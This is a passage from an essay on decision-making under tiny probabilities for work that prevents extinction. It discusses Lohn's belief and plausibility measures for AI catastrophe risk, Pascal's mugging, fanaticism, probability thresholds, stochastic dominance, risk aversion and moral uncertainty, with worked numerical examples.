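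A critic can say that counting the share of the range on which an option succeeds treats all values as equally likely, which brings back the even spread of probability that the donor refused to adopt. A planner avoids this only if one option meets the standard on every model, or on all but a few that nobody finds credible. DiGiovanni objects more generally to comparing actions by heuristics, an approach that Thorstad and Mogensen have defended, because a person who follows a rule of thumb still needs a reason to believe that it leads to better consequences. A planner could reply that people adopt such rules because they have no reliable way to compare total consequences.

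### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting more than one number for the risk of AI catastrophe. He thinks a single probability mixes up randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on its faces. He takes two measures from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

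Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one.
- The probability, if you go by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly don't have a star.

He writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the evidence for divided by the sum of the evidence for and against, so it doesn't reflect how much is unknown. An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case the expert has strong evidence that catastrophe won't happen, and the Plausibility is 25%. In the second the expert knows almost nothing, and the Plausibility is 99.7%.

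This lets Lohn describe disagreements more precisely. Two groups that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe and how much they think is unknown. He recommends that officials ask experts for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

He admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on things nobody can measure, that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that the two measures aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability. He also admits that different methods of combining experts' assessments give different and sometimes paradoxical results. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe and the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe,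 their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method.

A high Plausibility can also mislead. Lohn notes that the numbers for AI may be alarmingly large and prompt more aggressive policy. But a claim about which nobody knows anything has a Plausibility near 100%, including the claim that the aggressive policy will itself cause a catastrophe.

The brief contains no rule for ranking actions, and measures of the total risk can't rank them. If catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% both with and without some action, those ranges don't show whether the action helps. The measures would have to describe the action's effect. Suppose the evidence that the donor's research lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵ has a strength of 10%, the evidence that it raises the risk by 2 × 10⁻⁶ has a strength of 5%, and the remaining 85% is ignorance. If all of that 85% is assigned to harm, the research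 causes about 6,600 deaths in expectation. If it is all assigned to benefit, the research saves about 77,000 lives. Because the result is again a range, the donor needs one of the earlier rules to choose. Under the worst-case rule, they should fund the research only if their Belief that it works is above 17.7%.

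## Whether to maximise expected value when the probability is tiny

A person who assigns a precise probability to each outcome still needs a reason to maximise expected value. Suppose someone knows that a year of their work will lower the probability of extinction by exactly one in ten million. If only people now alive count, the expected gain is 820 lives, but the work will almost certainly make no difference.

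The best-known objection to choosing such long shots is Pascal's mugging, a story the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a version Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, which at those odds are worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Whatever chance Pascal names, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

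Pascal could protect himself by doubting larger promises more, as Karnofsky's correction does. This is a good defence against liars, but it doesn't help when sound evidence supports a tiny probability.

### Everyday long shots

People often act on small probabilities. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile trip carries a risk of roughly one in 8 million, and wearing a seat belt cuts that risk by about half. Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit each of 330 million people by $100, the expected benefit of voting for that candidate is $550.

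| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Gowers's institute, if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points | One in 1,000 |
| One extra AI safety researcher, on a low estimate | One in 100,000 |
| Wearing a seat belt for ten miles | One in 17 million |
| Voting for a US president | One in 60 million |
| The whole asteroid survey | One in 3 billion |
| $100 of the survey's budget | One in 2 quadrillion |
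| Bostrom's smallest example | 10⁻²⁰ |

Someone who wears a seat belt can't dismiss work to prevent extinction just because its chance of success is small. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to name a view that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future but not the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

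Wearing a seat belt seems sensible partly because people make many trips. Across 50,000 ten-mile trips, the chance that a belt saves your life adds up to about 0.3%. By contrast, someone who had taken a gamble every second since the Big Bang, each with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of winning, would have only about a 0.4% chance of having won even once.

### A chain of good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to draw a line between these cases. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

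The devil could make the same offers with lives. If he starts by offering to save 1,000 people for certain, the probability falls to one in a million after about 13,800 swaps and to 10⁻²⁰ after about 46,000.

The argument needs two premises:

- Each swap is an improvement, because a reward ten times as large more than makes up for a 0.1% fall in its probability.
- Betterness is transitive, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

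Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first, so anyone who rejects this must give up one of the premises. Beckstead and Thomas call a view "timid" if someone who holds it would turn down one of the swaps, and "reckless" if they would accept the last ticket. Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism, although some writers, such as Birnbaum (2025) in *Against being fanatical*, use "fanaticism" for infinite rewards as well as huge finite ones.

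Timidity is harder to accept in particular cases than in the abstract. A timid person might say that no number of lives saved at a 9.9% chance would be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose the 10% gamble is changed so that success saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise, which is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and further changes follow the same pattern. After 1,000 changes, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change multiplies the likely gain from success by ten and lowers the unlikely one by only one life, yet the timid person has to say that at least one change was no improvement.

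Timid theories usually put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The value of an action then depends on how close the universe's total value already is to that limit. If distant galaxies hold enough flourishing civilisations, preventing human extinction would hardly matter, even though nobody here can affect those galaxies or be affected by them.

Fanaticism has problems of its own. Suppose a ticket has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. However many lives the ticket turns out to save, an owner who maximises expected value should prefer to hand back the result and draw again. This gamble, the St Petersburg game, is therefore better than each of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem arises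 for any fanatical view, including those that don't use expected value.

Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's Wager. If some finite reward at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ beats a sure good, then an infinite reward at the same probability must beat it too. A fanatic should therefore prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. Its members could build a utopia, but as long as they have any doubt, they devote nearly all their resources to looking for infinite value.

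For now, the same actions may serve both goals, because a civilisation that survives is more likely to find infinite value if there is any. But a person would then be preventing extinction mainly for that remote possibility, and the billions of people extinction would kill would be a minor consideration.

Ordinary expected value can't rank a 10% chance of an infinite reward above a 1% chance, because both are worth infinity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) treats some infinite expected values as smaller than others. This requires giving up continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, or rewriting it to allow infinitely small probabilities.

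### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that would certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance.

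He accepts that this is counterintuitive, but doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people neglect probabilities they should care about. They are much weaker evidence that people are wrong to neglect 10⁻²⁰, which is a billion billion times smaller than 1%.

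His argument from scale doesn't depend on intuitions about tiny probabilities. Suppose that no reward at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is worth giving up 1,000 certain lives. There are then two possibilities:

- Some reward at that probability is worth giving up one certain life. Multiplying everything in that choice by 1,000 then reverses the verdict, although the odds and proportions are the same.
- No reward at that probability is worth giving up any certain good, however small. Somewhere between 10⁻²⁰ and certainty there must then be two almost equal probabilities such that the slightest good at the higher one is at least as good as any reward at the lower one.

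Wilkinson finds both options absurd, but a person who wants to reject fanaticism would do better to accept that scale can affect which gamble is better. He argues that scale shouldn't matter because an extra life is worth the same however many lives there already are. But someone can agree about the value of lives and still be more cautious when more of them are at stake, as a person who would bet $10 on a coin toss might refuse to bet their house. Valuing every life equally doesn't settle which attitude to risk to have.

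### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argues that nobody can work out probabilities with unlimited precision, so any rule for making decisions must tolerate small errors. A person who may ignore outcomes with zero probability may therefore also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the rule of ignoring small probabilities, so a person who may ignore those below one in a million may also ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually all of them.

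Monton argues that maximising expected value works well in the long run, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to have a realistic chance of winning a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. This argument is more persuasive for choices about a person's own life than for charity, where many people are making choices and some of their long shots will succeed.

Nobody has a good way of choosing the threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, and Monton suggests about one in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold would rule out wearing a seat belt for a single trip and the extra safety researcher, while Monton's would allow even the asteroid survey. Any threshold also accepts gambles just above it that are as strange as those it rejects just below it.

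One moral reason to want a threshold is that it would permit actions such as driving to work, which carry a minuscule risk of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses what people who think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should say about such actions.

A harder problem is how to divide up the outcomes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and the rule ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Extinction could happen in many ways and on many dates. If it is divided into a million equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in ten million, so the rule ignores them all.

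A threshold can also lead a person to pay to make a commitment and then pay again to undo it. Suppose a bill that would give a donor some money has a 50% chance of passing. The donor could spend the money on a health programme that saves 1,000 lives, or on research with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Before the vote, the research has an overall chance of 0.75 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the donor would pay a small fee to commit the money to health. If the bill passes, the chance rises to 1.5 in a million, and the research is worth 12,300 expected lives. The donor would then pay another fee to get out of the commitment, even though they already knew the bill might pass.

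Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme at each end, up to a total probability such as one in a million, except to break ties. Splitting extinction into a million versions then makes no difference, because they are all about equally bad and sit together in the ranking. Tail discounting still has the sudden jump at the threshold.

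### Ten thousand small contributions

Suppose that 10,000 people could each lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million, and that their effects add up. Together they would lower it by one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, saving 8.2 million lives in expectation. If each of them ignores any effect below one in a million, none of them will act.

The threshold leads to a different conclusion if the same people work for one organisation. A donor who paid all 10,000 would be buying a reduction of one in 1,000 and, under the threshold, should go ahead. Even groups of ten would reach the threshold. But the work, the cost and the effect on extinction are the same in every case, so a rule that depends on how people organise themselves can't be a good guide to what the work is worth.

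One solution is to compare the threshold with the total risk of extinction instead of one person's effect on it. A total risk of 10% would be far above one in a million. Tail discounting, which ignores the worst one-in-a-million share of outcomes, would then leave out only a hundred-thousandth of the extinction risk. Each person's contribution would count in full, as 820 expected lives. The same rule lets Pascal refuse the mugger, because the promised reward would be an extreme outcome with a total probability of only 10⁻¹⁶.

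However, a threshold on the total risk hardly limits expected value in the case that worries people most. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is also a reduction in a total risk of 10%, so it would count in full. With a 1% credence in 10⁵² future lives, it would be worth 10³⁰ expected lives and outweigh any ordinary good. Applying the threshold to each person's effect instead would rule out too much. In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen similarly argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't refute longtermism.

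A threshold on the total risk also depends on the period over which the risk is counted. If the risk of extinction were one in ten million per day, someone who considered each day separately would ignore it every time, although it adds up to about 0.37% per century. The period should therefore last as long as the effects of the choice, which for extinction is a very long time.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

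In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) uses stochastic dominance to try to separate reasonable long shots from unreasonable ones without anyone having to choose a threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the first can pay $2. Almost every decision theorist agrees that a person should not choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes this as the only rule, so a person may choose any option that no other option dominates.

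On its own, this rule is very permissive. It doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. It becomes much stricter when people care about the total value of the world and are very unsure what that total is.

In Tarsney's example, Methuselah is the only conscious being in the universe. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates the other. Then he learns that a magic box will add or subtract a random number of years, often many thousands. If he takes the 100 years, his chance of ending up with at least 100 happy years is 50%, since the box is as likely to subtract as to add. If he takes the gamble, the chance is 50.2%. The gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any other total too, so he should take it.

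For a donor who wants the universe to contain as much value as possible, everything the donor can't affect plays the part of the box. Suppose the donor can save n lives for certain, or take a long shot with probability p of saving or creating a much larger number, a. Let s be the width of the donor's uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe, measured in lives. The long shot dominates when, roughly,

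p > n / (the smaller of a and s)

If the stake a is smaller than s, this is almost the same as choosing the higher expected value. If a is larger than s, increasing it further has almost no effect, and p has to exceed n/s however large a is.

Tarsney cautiously sets s, the scale of background uncertainty, at a billion lives. A long shot with a huge stake then stochastically dominates saving one life for certain if its probability is above roughly 10⁻⁹. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰ it doesn't dominate, even with 10⁵² lives at stake, and the donor may choose either option. If the sure option saves 1,000 lives, the long shot needs a probability of about one in a million to dominate.

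The proposal's weak point is that its dividing line depends on s. Tarsney thinks s should be much larger than a billion, because the universe has no known upper limit on its size. If s is 10¹⁵, the line for one life falls to 10⁻¹⁵. Someone whose uncertainty stretched to 10³⁰ lives would also have to accept gambles with probabilities around 10⁻³⁰. The argument therefore supports acting on fairly small probabilities better than it supports refusing to act on extremely small ones.

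Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose someone would turn down a particular long shot if they knew how much value the past contained. Stochastic dominance may require them to accept it if they are unsure enough how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Yet they know that after years of archaeology they would be free to turn it down, whatever they had learned. He thinks it irrational for a choice to depend on ignorance in this way.

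Tarsney replies that the uncertainty removes the reason for the safe choice. Because of the box, Methuselah cannot defend taking the 100 years by saying that he would be sure of at least 100 happy years. This is convincing for someone who cares only about the total. A donor who cares about the particular people they help still has a guarantee, because those people will live whatever happened in the Indus Valley.

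### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather save 100 lives for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 210. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this preference. To value a gamble, a person starts with the value of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%.

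Caution makes preventing extinction more valuable if the person is cautious about the fate of the world, and less valuable if they are cautious about wasting their own effort. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the 90% chance of survival counts as 81%. Raising that chance by one in ten million adds 1.8 in ten million to the weighted figure, so a person who is cautious about the fate of the world values the work 1.8 times as highly as someone who maximises expected value. But if the person applies the function to the difference they make, the chance of one in ten million counts as one in 100 trillion, and the 820 expected lives become 0.00008.

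Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that caution can count against preventing extinction, because a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction. In his example, one fund works for a long happy future and another for a peaceful end to humanity. The first fund mostly raises the chance of a happy future, but it also raises the chance of a long, miserable one.

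Suppose, for example, that a long happy future is worth 100 and has a probability of 10%, a mediocre one is worth 10 and has 50%, early extinction is worth 0 and has 30%, and a long miserable future is worth −100 and has 10%. Following Pettigrew, the happy-future fund adds three units of probability to the happy future, two to the mediocre one and one to the miserable one, and takes six from extinction. The other fund adds six units to extinction and takes two from each of the remaining outcomes. The table gives the change in value per unit of probability.

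| Donation | Expected value | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Happy-future fund | +220 | −66 |
| Peaceful-end fund | −20 | +276 |

The cautious person gives a lot of weight to the one unit of added misery and little to the three units of added happiness, because a happy future is unlikely to begin with. Pettigrew thinks moral decisions should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, with extra weight for the most cautious.

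The result depends on how much the fund raises the probability of a miserable future. With these numbers, the cautious person supports the happy-future fund if that increase is less than about a fifth of the increase in the probability of a happy future. Pettigrew assumes it is a third, and defends this by pointing to research on dangerous viruses, which is meant to protect people but could help someone who wants to harm them. That is a reason to be careful about which work to fund, but it doesn't show that a third is right for work such as stocking bunkers or monitoring wastewater. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who counts only people now alive, since most of the misery would happen after those people had died.

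In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues against risk aversion in general. He says people should think of each choice as part of a long series in which gains and losses even out, so all but the most cautious would want to choose the highest expected value every time. This argument works well for medical trials or road safety but badly for extinction, because there is only one humanity, and all the efforts to protect it succeed or fail together.

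Stochastic dominance provides a better reply. Buchak's theory also forbids choosing a dominated option, so a cautious person has to allow for uncertainty about the rest of the universe. In the example above, Tarsney's theorem implies that donating to the happy-future fund dominates doing nothing if the person's uncertainty is at least about as wide as the gap between the miserable and happy futures. This holds however little the fund changes the odds. Accepting this reply means accepting that uncertainty about distant galaxies affects which charity to support.

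### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors worry less about risk to the world than about the chance that their own work will prove pointless. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this concern is a poor guide for someone who wants the world to go well.

Suppose a flood will kill 1,100 people if a coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Sending a rescue team would save 100 people either way, leaving 1,000 deaths on heads and none on tails. Opening a floodgate instead would leave no deaths on heads and 999 on tails. The floodgate is slightly better for the world, since both plans have a 50% chance of no deaths and its worst case has one death fewer. But the rescue team is certain to save 100 lives, while the floodgate either saves 1,100 people or causes 899 extra deaths. Someone who is cautious about the difference they make therefore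 chooses the rescue team, even though the floodgate stochastically dominates it.

Groups can also do badly when each member is cautious about the difference they personally make. Suppose 10,000 people can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. Such caution might lead all of them to choose the certain option, which would save 10,000 lives, when the gambles would almost certainly have saved more than 15,000.

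The group argument is weaker for extinction. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in ten million, there is a 99.9% chance that together they achieve nothing. Someone who dislikes long shots for their own sake can reasonably object to the whole project as well as to their own part in it. But they would also have to object to Gowers's institute, or to any government programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

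### Being unsure which rule is right

People who can't decide between these views may still have to be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who has some credence in several moral theories and treats this uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. If the person also prefers whatever all the theories agree is better, their overall scale of value must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales. This sum has no upper limit if any one of those scales has none. So a person with 1% credence in totalism and 99% in a view that limits how good the future can be should still accept a gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success if the reward is large enough.

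Beckstead and Thomas see this as a possible reason to doubt that people should handle moral uncertainty this way. One alternative is for people to follow whichever theory they find most credible. Someone torn between totalism and the limited view would then refuse every such long shot if their credence in totalism was 49%, but accept the best ones if it was 51%.
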